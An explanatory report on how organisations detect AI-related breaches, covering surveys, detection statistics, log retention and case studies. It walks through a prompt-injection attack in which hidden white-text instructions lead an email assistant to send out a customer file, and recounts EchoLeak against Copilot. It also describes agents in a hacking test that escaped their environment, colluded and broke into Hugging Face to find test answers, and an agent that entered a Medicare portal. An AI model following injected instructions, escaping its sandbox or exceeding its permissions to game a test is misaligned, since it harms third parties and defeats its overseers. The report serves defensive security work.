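In the earlier example, the 100 freight companies have 40 breaches and detect half of them. This time there are no false alarms, so the survey reports 20%. A year later it reports 30%, and the sponsor announces that AI breaches have risen by half.

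Suppose 40 of 100 companies have a breach and half of those detect it, so 20% report one in a survey. If the reported share later rises to 30%, the number of affected companies may have risen to 60, with detection still at 50%. But the share would also be 30% if the number had stayed at 40 and detection had improved to 75%, or if neither had changed and ten of the 60 unaffected companies had started counting staff chatbot use as a breach. Greater willingness to disclose breaches could also raise the reported share. The share can rise even when fewer companies have breaches. If the number of affected companies fell from 40 to 30 and detection improved from 50% to 80%, the reported share would rise from 20% to 24%.

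A rising share may therefore mean more breaches, better detection or a wider definition of a breach. Sponsors could narrow down the cause by keeping the survey's wording fixed and asking when each breach began. A company that has just started to look will find old breaches, whereas a real increase consists of recent ones. IBM's rise from 13% to over 20% would be much easier to interpret with those dates.

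### "Don't know" and "no"

Suppose 20 of 100 companies in a survey say they had a breach, 50 say they didn't and 30 say they don't know. If every yes and no is correct, the share of companies that had a breach is between 20% (if none of the 30 did) and 50% (if all of them did). The survey can't narrow that range without further assumptions.

The range is therefore as wide as the share of respondents who answered "don't know". That share was 8% for IBM in 2025, which gives a range of 13% to 21%, but HiddenLayer's 31% makes the range 31 points wide.

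A sponsor could drop the companies that can't tell whether they had a breach and report 20 out of 70, or 29%. That would assume they have breaches as often as the others, which is doubtful. A company without logs may also be careless about permissions, which would raise its risk, or it may keep no logs because it hardly uses AI, which would lower it.

Researchers can sometimes correct for missing answers. In the HIV study, 19 of the 244 pregnant participants refused the rapid test. Edwards and colleagues gave more weight to tested participants who resembled them in age, education and two other respects, and the estimate rose only from 2.4% to 2.5%. A survey sponsor could weight responses by company size and industry in the same way. But this works only if companies of the same size and industry are equally able to detect breaches, and companies that can't tell whether they had one are less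 able to do so than the rest.

The value of a "no" answer depends on how likely the company was to detect a breach. Suppose that 40% of companies had a breach and that there are no false alarms. If a company that would have caught 90% of breaches says no, there is still a 6% chance that it had one. For a company that would have caught 30%, the chance is 32%. For a company with no means of noticing a breach, it is 40%, the same as before it answered. Each percentage is one minus what epidemiologists call the negative predictive value, the probability that a negative result is correct. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula.

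Brackley's honest "no" in week ten was of the last kind. It meant "don't know", and should be counted that way when calculating the bounds. If 30 of the 50 companies that said no had never looked, the upper bound rises from 50% to 80%. Surveys seldom allow this adjustment, because they don't ask what respondents checked. One extra question, such as whether anyone had reviewed the AI system's logs that year, would help a lot.

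### What finding nothing shows

A company that looks for breaches and finds none can still estimate an upper limit on how common they are. Suppose Brackley had picked 300 of its assistant's interactions at random, had someone read each one, and found no breach. If 1% of all interactions were breaches, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. At any higher rate, a clean sample would be even less likely. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper limit. For a sample with no breaches, dividing three by the sample size gives approximately this limit.

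That limit holds only if the reader never misses a breach. If the reader catches half, a breach rate of 2% produces findings at a rate of 1%, so the upper limit doubles to about 2%. In general, the limit is about three divided by the product of the sample size and the detection rate. A reader who catches one breach in ten could rule out only rates above roughly 10%.

The detection rate also depends on the kind of attack. The instructions sent to Brackley were in white type on a white background. A reader who saw the emails only as they appear on screen, and didn't check what the assistant did next, would almost never detect this attack. Finding no breaches in a sample, however large, would then be almost no evidence that attacks of this kind hadn't happened.

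A clean sample is better at ruling out frequent breaches than rare ones. Even if the reader misses half of all breaches, 300 clean interactions make a breach rate of 5% very unlikely. But if the assistant handled 10,000 interactions in the period, an upper limit of 1% still means there could have been 100 breaches. If there was only one, as at Brackley, a sample of 300 had a 3% chance of including it. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, somebody would have to read about 30,000 interactions without missing a breach.

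The sample also has to be random. Checking three hundred interactions from a single quiet week, or from the one salesperson who volunteered, doesn't establish an upper limit on the breach rate in the rest of the company.

### Estimating what two methods both missed

A company that both monitors and searches can estimate its own detection rates by comparing the results. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then check what share of a later catch is marked.

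Suppose that monitoring finds 20 incidents in a year. A separate team, which hasn't seen the alerts, searches the same systems for the same period and finds 15 incidents, including five of the 20 that monitoring found. This suggests that the search catches about a quarter of all incidents. If 15 incidents are a quarter of the total, there were 60. The two methods together found 30 different incidents (20 plus 15, minus the five they share), so an estimated 30 remain unfound.

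With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. An overlap of four would have given a total of 75, and six would have given 50.

The calculation's main weakness is its assumption that incidents found by one method are no more likely than others to be found by the second. Some breaches are easier to find than others, whichever method is used. For example, a company might have 100 incidents, of which 20 are easy to find and 80 are hard. If monitoring and search each catch 80% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, each finds 20. On average, about 13 incidents will appear on both lists, nearly all of them easy ones. The calculation then gives 20 × 20 ÷ 13, or about 31 incidents. Having found 27, the company would conclude that it had missed about four, when it had missed 73.

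A large overlap between the breaches found by search and those found by monitoring can mean that both methods work well, or that both find the same easy cases. The second explanation is more likely when the two methods rely on the same logs, as they often do. Neither can then find a breach that left no trace in those logs, so it is usually safer to treat the estimated number of breaches as a minimum.

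Other errors make the estimate too high. If five of the 15 incidents from the search turned out to be harmless, and none of them was on the monitoring list, the estimate would fall from 60 to 40. The lists must therefore contain only confirmed incidents. The estimate is also too high if the search team avoids systems that monitoring already covers, or if the two teams record the same incident under different names.

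Mandiant's and IBM's published figures do not separate the two methods, but a company could do this calculation with its own records.

### Whether organisations that look more find more

If detection rates differ widely, organisations with better monitoring should report more breaches. The best available survey for checking this is the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which covers breaches of all kinds and has no separate category for AI. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned it with the Home Office, and neither sells security products.

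The research company Ipsos drew a random sample from a business database and interviewed 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. It asked for the senior person most responsible for cyber security, and conducted 96% of these interviews by telephone. Ipsos then weighted the answers to match the mix of UK businesses by size, sector and region. The survey leaves out sole traders.

A random sample can still be unrepresentative, because businesses can refuse to take part. According to DSIT's technical report on the survey, 7% of the businesses Ipsos tried to reach took part, or 13% after allowing for unusable and ineligible contacts. The report notes that a low response rate creates the potential for bias but is not a measure of it. It also suggests, without direct evidence, that businesses with serious incidents may be less willing to take part.

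Larger businesses both monitor more and identify more breaches:

| Business size | Identified a breach or attack | Logging or monitoring | True share if detection is 90% at every size | Detection rate if the true share is 75% at every size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (1–9 staff) | 42% | – | 47% | 56% |
| Small (10–49) | 46% | – | 51% | 61% |
| Medium (50–249) | 65% | 80% | 72% | 87% |
| Large (250 or more) | 69% | 91% | 77% | 92% |
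| All businesses | 43% | 48% | 48% | 57% |

A dash means that DSIT's main report gives no figure. The last two columns are calculations rather than survey results, and they assume no false alarms. They show that businesses could all notice breaches equally well, with large ones having more, or could all have breaches equally often, with small ones missing nearly half. Any mixture of the two would also fit the survey answers.

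Size alone could easily produce the pattern, as it could in the AI surveys. If each employee had a 10% chance per year of receiving a fraudulent email and mentioning it to whoever answers the survey, a business with five staff would have a 41% chance of reporting an attack, and one with 50 staff a chance of over 99%. The real rise is much more gradual, partly because employees' experiences are not independent. Larger businesses are also more likely to buy monitoring tools, so monitoring and reported breaches would rise together even if the tools never detected anything.

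The comparison between medium and large businesses is also inconclusive. Monitoring is 11 percentage points more common in large businesses, but identified breaches are only four points more common. With 155 large businesses in the sample, chance could easily explain the four-point gap.

Cause and effect may also be reversed, with a breach leading a business to start monitoring. In the UK survey, 8% of affected businesses had made governance changes, such as increased monitoring, since their most disruptive breach or attack. Among those that had suffered a material loss from it, the figure was 18%. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, that simple statistical relationships between security and harm can be spurious.

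*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* tries to get around the problem using an official survey of Israeli firms. It uses answers about a cybersecurity directive as an instrumental variable, meaning something that influences whether firms adopt precautions but has no other effect on whether they have incidents. It finds that having more security controls made firms less likely to have an incident. An earlier version of the paper (2022) adds that the true benefit is probably larger than the estimate, because firms that invest little in security may not know about attacks on them. Better-protected firms can thus have fewer incidents but report a larger proportion of them, so a study that relies on reports will understate how much protection helps.

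The UK figures also measure only loosely how many businesses look for breaches and how many find them. DSIT counts a business as having logging or monitoring if it used a specific security monitoring tool in the past year or monitors user activity at all. Neither condition requires anybody to read the results. The organisations interviewed typically had software that monitored phishing attacks but rarely used it to track or analyse them. At one healthcare charity, the IT team learned of an increase in phishing because staff reported it.

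However, the survey question asks about attacks "even if they ended up having no impact on you", which includes fraudulent emails that staff received and ignored. Phishing affected 38% of businesses, and just over half of those that identified anything had experienced only phishing. Only 1% reported that outsiders had gained unauthorised access to files or networks, which is much closer to what Brackley suffered. The 43% therefore mainly measures how many businesses noticed fraudulent emails.

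Even that is probably too low. Among large businesses (those with at least 250 staff), 37% did not report any phishing, although one large business told interviewers that it blocked over 1,000 attempts a week. So many businesses are unlikely to have gone a year without a single fraudulent email. Some respondents probably didn't think blocked or ignored emails were worth mentioning, or never heard about them. "Don't know" answers also lower the figure, because businesses that give them are counted among those that identified nothing. Interviewers do not read that option aloud, so businesses have to volunteer it.

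The trend is no easier to interpret. The share of businesses identifying a breach or attack fell from 50% in 2023/2024 to 43% in 2024/2025 and then stayed there. The fall was mostly among small and micro businesses. DSIT can't compare these results with earlier years, because it significantly reworded the question in 2023/2024. Some interviewees, particularly at larger organisations, thought phishing had increased. DSIT says it is unclear whether they were seeing more attacks or had better software for spotting them.

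DSIT warns that its findings may underestimate the extent of breaches, because they include only those that organisations "were able to identify and willing to report". It also suggests that the figures for micro and small businesses may be lower because these businesses have less sophisticated monitoring, and so identify and report fewer of their breaches. That is plausible, but the survey can't show it. Comparing businesses of the same size and sector with and without monitoring would provide some evidence. A better test would be to give monitoring to a randomly chosen half of a group of businesses and see whether that half reported more breaches than the other half.

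## Searching for breaches and monitoring for them

Brackley could have found its leak by searching its old mail logs. Monitoring could have revealed it much sooner if a rule on the mail server had raised an alert when the assistant sent a customer file to an address it had never written to, and somebody had checked the alert that morning. Unlike a search of past records, monitoring is continuous and covers present activity, but only on systems that somebody has connected to it.

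| | Search | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Anything that has left traces by the time the search ends, including systems nobody knew about | Activity on connected systems, from the day somebody connects them |
| How soon it reveals a breach | When the next search reaches it, often weeks later | Within minutes or days, if a rule matches |
| What it depends on | Surviving records, and people who know what to look for | Telemetry, suitable rules, and somebody who acts on alerts |

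Companies need to both search for breaches and monitor for them. A company can't monitor an AI agent it doesn't know about, so it has to search for its agents first. Most searches, in turn, rely on telemetry that somebody set up beforehand. Companies can use the same rule for both, running it on today's messages to monitor and on last year's to search.

### Five kinds of search

A log review means reading stored records for signs of misuse. Brackley's IT manager might list every message the assistant sent outside the company and open the attachments. A threat hunt also uses records, but it starts from a guess about a particular kind of attack. A manager who had read about prompt injection might look for incoming emails whose text is the same colour as the background.

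An inventory scan searches devices, network traffic and account permissions for unregistered AI tools, not for breaches. It could find a clerk's personal chatbot, but probably not what the clerk had pasted into it. An audit compares what a company does with what its rules require. Brackley's assistant would have passed an audit, because Brackley had granted every permission that the assistant used to leak the file.

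Outside researchers look for ways to break into a system, whether or not its owner invited them to, and report what they find. Their work shows that somebody could break in, but the owner still needs to review the logs to learn whether anybody already has.

A company can scan and audit its systems and hire researchers every year without ever looking for a breach. Survey questions tend to cover inventories and audits, so a company that answers yes may never have checked its logs for signs of one.

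### Three parts of monitoring

Weaknesses in the three parts of monitoring (telemetry, rules and response) compound. If Brackley's telemetry covered 80% of breaches, its rules matched 80% of those, and somebody responded properly to 80% of the resulting alerts, the detection rate would be only 51%.

In a Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey for Token Security, only 11% of respondents said that their systems automatically block an AI agent's action when it exceeds the agent's scope. Another 38% require a person to approve the action, and 24% require a log entry, which helps only if somebody reads the log.

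### Four borderline cases

A company that keeps logs but never reads them is neither searching nor monitoring, though it could use the logs for both. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its task and acted deceptively. No agent in the catalogued cases effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring "could catch all of them if applied". However, the catalogue can include only incidents that somebody discovered, and an agent that had erased its logs would be less likely to appear in it.

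If alerts go to an inbox that nobody opens, the company has telemetry and rules but no monitoring. If somebody opens the inbox every Friday, this works like a weekly search, and an alert waits three and a half days on average. If somebody reads an alert promptly but misjudges it, the company is monitoring, because all three parts are in place, but the monitoring has failed. A staff rota would fix the unread inbox but not the misjudgement.

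A supplier may also monitor on a customer's behalf. If Brackley paid a security firm to receive the assistant's telemetry and ring the IT manager about anything suspicious, Brackley would be monitoring through the firm's staff. The company that sells the assistant may also watch its own platform, but for its own purposes. That company decides what to look for and when to tell customers, so Brackley should treat any warning from it as notice from an outsider. A manager could honestly describe either arrangement as "monitored" in a survey.

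Finally, a news story may prompt a search. Suppose Brackley's manager reads that thieves have attacked other users of the same assistant, checks the logs and finds the leak. This counts as a search and as a discovery by Brackley's own staff, but somebody else had to notice the attacks first. A company that searches only after news stories has almost no chance of finding an attack aimed at it alone.

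### How long a breach waits for a search

Suppose Brackley searches its mail logs every 90 days and each search finds every breach since the previous search. A breach that begins at a random moment then goes undetected for between zero and 90 days, or 45 on average. Brackley learned of its leak after 77 days, when the customer rang, so a quarterly search would have had an 86% chance (77 ÷ 90) of finding it sooner.

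Real searches miss things, and a breach that one search misses has to wait for the next. If the traces last and each search has a probability *p* of finding a given breach, the average wait is:

90 × (1/*p* − 1/2) days

That gives an average of 135 days if a search finds half of all breaches, and 255 days if it finds 30%. Searching more often can make up for a low detection rate. A weekly search that finds 30% would take only about 20 days on average. But the formula assumes that searches are independent, and often they aren't. Somebody who overlooks white text on a white background in January will probably overlook it in April too.

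The traces may not last either. Brackley's leak was a single email, so once the server deletes the log entry there may be nothing left to find. If Brackley kept its logs for 30 days and searched them every 90, it would delete the entries for two thirds of such leaks before anybody looked. The leaks it found would be 15 days old on average, so Brackley would seem to discover leaks three times as fast as a company that searched equally often but kept all its logs and found everything.

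Keeping logs for longer also lets more than one search cover the same leak. If an organisation keeps logs for 90 days and searches them every 90 days, each leak is covered only once, so a search that catches half of the leaks leaves the other half undiscovered. Keeping logs for 180 days while still searching every 90 days covers each leak twice and raises the share found from 50% to 75%, again assuming the second search catches half of the leaks the first one missed.

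Monitoring can raise an alert within minutes of a rule matching, without waiting for a scheduled date. A breach that matches no rule stays hidden until it is discovered some other way.

Even a prompt alert may come too late to stop the damage. The assistant sent Brackley's file within seconds, and some intrusions by people now move about as fast. Kutscher reports that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and a second group taking over the access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Nobody can read and answer an alert in that time. Early discovery can still limit later harm. It would have let Brackley warn its customers about their bank details eleven weeks sooner.

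IBM (2025) found that breaches cost $900,000 less when organisations detected them internally than when the attacker disclosed them. This comparison probably overstates how much early discovery saves, because attackers mostly announce a breach to extort money, and extortion is expensive however soon the victim finds out.

### What 90 days of logs leave out

An intruder who stays inside a network keeps leaving traces, so even a late search can find the intruder, but it cannot recover the beginning of the intrusion. Kutscher describes intruders who used the BRICKSTORM backdoor and stayed for nearly 400 days, while organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. If a search finds such an intruder on day 400, the logs from the first 310 days, more than three quarters of the intrusion, are already gone.

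According to Kutscher, this prevents the victim from seeing how the intruder got in or how far the intrusion reached. The victim may then remove the intruder without closing the way in. It also can't tell which customers to warn, because it doesn't know which files the intruder took in the first 310 days.

Most intrusions are much shorter. Mandiant's median dwell time was 14 days, so 90-day logs would have covered the whole intrusion in more than half of its cases. The median for espionage, where intruders try hardest to stay hidden, was 122 days, so logs kept for the usual 90 days would not have covered the start of more than half of those intrusions.

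Kutscher recommends keeping logs for well over 90 days and copying them from network devices to central storage. Attackers using BRICKSTORM hid on such devices, which have little storage of their own and can't run the usual security software. With an AI agent, it also matters which records the company keeps. Brackley's mail log would show that the assistant had sent a file, but only the stored prompt would show the planted instructions. Without the prompt, the manager might well blame the salesperson.

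### What surveys say about looking

Several surveys ask organisations both what breaches they have found and how they look for them. Pairing the answers may seem to show how well detection works.

| Survey | What respondents had found | How they looked |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer, second report | 74% knew of an AI breach in 2024 | 32% were deploying technology against threats to AI |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 82% had discovered unknown AI agents | 68% were highly confident in their visibility |
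| IBM, 2025 | 20% had a breach due to shadow AI | 34% of those with an AI policy regularly audited for unapproved AI |
| Check Point | 54% had a confirmed AI-related incident | 5% had full visibility of AI tools, and 5% had security tools that reliably tell legitimate AI activity from suspicious activity |
| Gravitee | 88% had experienced or suspected an agent incident | 47% of agents were "not actively monitored and not secured" |

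HiddenLayer's two figures show that companies could discover a breach without dedicated technology. If both figures describe the same 250 companies, at least 42% (74 minus 32) knew of a breach without having deployed any. They may have found it through ordinary security monitoring, or somebody may have told them. "A technology solution" also doesn't have to mean monitoring, since a filter that blocks malicious prompts would count too.

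In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 68% of respondents were confident in their visibility and 82% had found agents they didn't know about, so at least half must have been in both groups. The alliance says the discoveries contradict the confidence. They might, especially for the 41% who found unknown agents more than once. But a good inventory scan also finds unknown agents, and a company that has just finished one has more reason to be confident than before. The 18% who didn't report finding any may have had none, or may never have looked.

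The Cloud Security Alliance's full report, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), adds that 59% of respondents monitor their agents periodically. Periodic monitoring is closer to a series of searches than to continuous monitoring, and how soon it reveals a breach depends on the time between checks.

IBM's 34% leaves out the 63% of organisations that had no finished AI policy, so only about 13% of the sample had both a policy and regular audits. Others may have audited without a policy. If few did, some of the 20% with a shadow AI breach must have learned of it in another way. Every organisation in the sample had also been through a data breach, which gives a company an unusually good reason to start auditing.

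Check Point's survey compares searching and monitoring most directly. Asked how they detect shadow AI on company devices, 12% of respondents said they had real-time detection and alerts, and 38% relied on periodic scans or audits. Another 34% relied on staff following the policy, which is neither searching nor monitoring. So about three times as many organisations searched for unapproved tools as monitored for them. The two 5% figures use a stricter standard, since a careful manager with decent tools might hesitate to call their visibility "full" or their tools reliable.

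Gravitee's 47% is a share of agents, not of companies. It could mean that every company leaves about half of its agents unmonitored, or that roughly half the companies monitor all of their agents and the rest monitor none. The wording also combines monitoring with security. An agent that is secured but not monitored would presumably not count, so the share without monitoring could be higher than 47%.

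None of these pairs gives a detection rate, because calculating one requires the total number of breaches, including those nobody found. The share of organisations with a particular tool does not give the rate either, because an organisation can own a tool and still miss breaches. Publishing each company's answers would help only a little, because the comparison would be as ambiguous as the one in the UK survey.

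A company can measure its detection rate by staging breaches. If testers carried out 20 harmless breaches without warning and the monitoring team noticed six, the detection rate for breaches of that kind would be about 30%. No survey in the table asked respondents for the results of such tests.

### Salesloft Drift: a warning from the supplier's side

Drift is an AI chat agent from the software company Salesloft. Customers connect it to other services, such as Salesforce, where they keep sales records, by using access tokens. These tokens let one service into another without a password. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts from as early as 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August.

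Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and cut all connections between Drift and Salesforce the next day, according to the security company Field Effect. Google published its report on 26 August (Foulger, 2026, *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident*). A customer that had not spotted the exports itself would therefore have learned of the breach from Salesloft after 11 days at the earliest, or from Google's report after 18.

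Google's advisory told customers to investigate every system connected to Drift for signs of unauthorised access. News prompted this search, and its scope depended on what had been reported. At first the theft seemed to affect only Salesforce. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that Google's researchers discovered these further attacks and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Customers who had checked Salesforce and found nothing had to search again.

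The supplier's one advantage over its customers was that it could cut off everyone's connections at once. A customer's own search could at best have protected that customer.

### Hugging Face: the victim noticed first

The Drift theft was clearly an AI breach. In the remaining cases, AI agents broke into what were mostly ordinary servers and business software. These count as AI breaches only if an agent that exceeds its owner's intentions is considered misused. They are useful here because both the agents' owners and the organisations whose systems were entered have described how they found out.

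In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. They compromised parts of the company's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts through the company's security telemetry, and that a combination of signals revealed the compromise. The disclosure is dated Thursday 16 July and says the detection happened "earlier this week", which is at most about five days after the agents first reached the production servers. The agents had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That change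 suggests a weekend alert may have waited for a response, although the company does not say so.

After monitoring revealed an intrusion, Hugging Face staff used AI agents to search more than 17,000 recorded events and establish what the intruders had touched. This took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face still didn't know whose agents the intruders were.

OpenAI, meanwhile, had seen several warning signs. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes them:

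| Date in 2026 | Sign | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Leaders of incident response did not grasp the significance of the board until after early July |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to a hacking test and let the test continue |
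| 5 July | An alert after an internal software server had failed | Responders found that agents had taken over the server, and shut it down; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

One team at OpenAI had seen the message board by late May, and responders came across it again on 27 June. Somebody answered the alert that day but misjudged it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks that the agents were colluding, which seems too simple given these earlier sightings. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

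The table lists no alerts between 8 July, when the agents regained internet access, and 13 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July after reading its disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

On 20 July, while following up the previous day's alert, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two, because its own investigation had identified them as stolen. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as when OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

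OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". The technical report supports a narrower claim. Monitoring started the investigation, but the alert of 19 July concerned what agents were doing to OpenAI's own systems, which the report says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI linked the agents to the attack by comparing findings with the victim, nine days after the agents had reached Hugging Face's servers. An analyst could reasonably record the discovery as either internal or external.

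### The Medicare portal: found in old records

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the agent accessed non-public files, but that investigators had found no evidence that it accessed personal information. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI said it learned of it in August, while reviewing "misaligned model activity".

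Documents tabled in Australia's parliament give more exact dates. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI documents the incident, after reviewing old agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
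| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI emailed the agency 83 days after the breach. It took at most 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it, so about a third of the delay came after detection. The prime minister announced the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened.

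OpenAI sent the email at 2.42 in the morning to an address for cyber security tips from the public. Staff found it more than 35 hours later, at 2.12 in the afternoon of the following day, during what the documents call a "daily sweep", although a daily check should have found it within 24 hours. The email described a "security vulnerability", which may be why staff spent the next few days testing whether the weakness was real. The prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

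Ax Sharma, head of research at the security company Manifold Security, told Coker that if OpenAI can't see its own agents doing this in real time, other organisations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring. Live monitoring at OpenAI could have removed most of the first 54 days of the delay, but not the 29 that followed. Services Australia had no control over what OpenAI monitored. To notice the breach without relying on OpenAI, the agency would have had to monitor its own portal.

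The case also shows that finding a breach can depend on how long an organisation keeps its records. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and it could find a breach from June only because the company still had the records. If OpenAI had deleted them after 30 days, a review in August would have missed that breach.

### Whether OpenAI's later disclosures came from alerts

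The Medicare breach was one of several that OpenAI disclosed after the Hugging Face incident. The breaches whose discovery is documented were found by reviewing past activity. On 28 July, OpenAI said that its "ongoing review" had found a few cases in which its agents used exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services. The technical report's account of how agents took administrator control of an internal server on 26 June also comes from the later investigation. The alert the next day covered only the scanning.

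It is less clear how OpenAI learned about a case involving DseWiki, a German-language coding forum. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits there from mid-May, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The forum's moderators began deleting the pages in June. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI. The independent researchers who made the case public took this as a sign that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down. Their explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show whether an alert, a review or a complaint led the staff to the site.

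OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks before the researchers published, and said it had not disclosed the case because it resembled others it had already shared. Counts of disclosed incidents therefore depend on what companies choose to disclose as well as what they detect.

OpenAI's products include an automatic reviewer that checks what agents do, but it was not running during the hacking tests. When OpenAI later ran the reviewer on records from the Hugging Face incident, it flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. OpenAI's report says it flagged "a multitude" of actions, but doesn't give the percentage of dangerous actions it caught or show how many harmless actions it would have flagged in the same tests.

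### Cathedral and Anthropic: a partial detection

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral revealed that its AI agents had entered the business systems of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. This was a real intrusion, carried out by outside researchers as a search. The agents got in through other companies' software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). They reached internal messages, salaries and job offers.

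Cathedral and Anthropic both have a claim to the discovery. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), relaying The Washington Post, quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring detected part of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it blocked the access the same day. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) gives the same account in English. In the quoted statement, Anthropic doesn't say how much of the activity it detected, or whether the alerts alone would have led it to the rest.

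Anthropic also said it had no evidence that anyone other than Cathedral had exploited the weaknesses. If Anthropic based this only on a lack of earlier alerts, the assurance is weak, because its alerts missed some of what Cathedral did. A review of complete logs going back to when the weaknesses first appeared would be much stronger evidence.

Cathedral and Anthropic could learn more from this case than from any of the surveys. Cathedral should have a record of every step its agents took, and Anthropic has a record of its alerts. Matching these records would show which steps the monitoring caught, how quickly it caught them, and which it missed.

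## Why AI breaches are hard to detect even with monitoring

Most security tools look for things that intruders do and employees don't, such as logging in from an unfamiliar country, running malware or opening files without permission. Brackley's leak involved none of these, because the email assistant worked through a salesperson's valid account and stayed within its permissions.

### One injection, step by step

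| Step | What ordinary tools record | Why it looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Sender, subject, size, and the result of a malware scan | It is plain text with no attachment, like the quote requests that come in every day |
| The assistant reads it | The salesperson's account opened a message | The assistant reads every message |
| The assistant finds the customer file on the shared drive | Account, file name and time | The salesperson has permission to open the file and often does |
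| The assistant emails the file out | Recipient, size and time | Sales staff send attachments to new contacts all the time |

Between the second and third steps, the assistant starts following the instructions in the stranger's email instead of the salesperson's. This decisive change happens inside the model, so neither the mail server nor the file server records it.

Log entries from a breach look more suspicious together than separately. For example, an account receives an email from a stranger, and seconds later it opens the customer file and sends it to an outside address. To see this sequence, someone has to combine logs from several systems and match their times and account names. Even then, it resembles ordinary work, such as an AI assistant finding and sending a document that a customer requested.

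Data loss prevention software is the ordinary tool most likely to catch this leak, because it can recognise bank details in an outgoing file no matter who sends it. It might also flag the invoices that Brackley's accounts staff send every day, unless somebody had set it up to distinguish them from a leak. A ban on sending files outside the company would have stopped the leak even if nobody recognised the attack.

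### EchoLeak

Researchers have shown that a similar attack worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that answers questions using a worker's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw in Copilot that let an outsider obtain confidential data by sending one email.

The email carried no malware, and its instructions read like ordinary business text. Microsoft's classifier for spotting injections missed it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the planted instructions. The data then left in a web request that the employee's own software made automatically, through a trusted Microsoft service. The employee did not have to click anything and would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

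EchoLeak was a vulnerability that no known breach has used. Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found it in January 2025 and told Microsoft privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from an AI product in real use, but Aim Labs did this as a demonstration.

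According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Customers would have struggled to check this, because their network logs would have shown only more traffic to Microsoft. The assurance therefore depends on how much Microsoft's records covered and how thoroughly its staff searched them.

### The records that would explain an attack

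To reconstruct an attack like the one on Brackley, an investigator needs five kinds of telemetry. When a supplier runs the assistant, the customer may hold only some of them:

| Record | What it would show at Brackley | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The salesperson never asked for the file to go out | Supplier |
| Retrieved content | The planted instructions | Supplier; Brackley has the original email unless somebody deletes it |
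| Tool calls | The search for the file, then the sending of it | Supplier; Brackley's servers log the results |
| Identity used | Whether the assistant or the salesperson acted | Both, if the assistant has an identity of its own |
| Output | What the assistant sent, and what it told the salesperson | Supplier; Brackley's mail server has the sent message |

According to Microsoft's documentation, the standard audit records for Copilot give the user, the time and the files or emails that Copilot opened. They identify each prompt and response by a number but leave out the text. For agents that customers build with Copilot Studio, Microsoft says a separate product "attempts to retrieve" the conversation.

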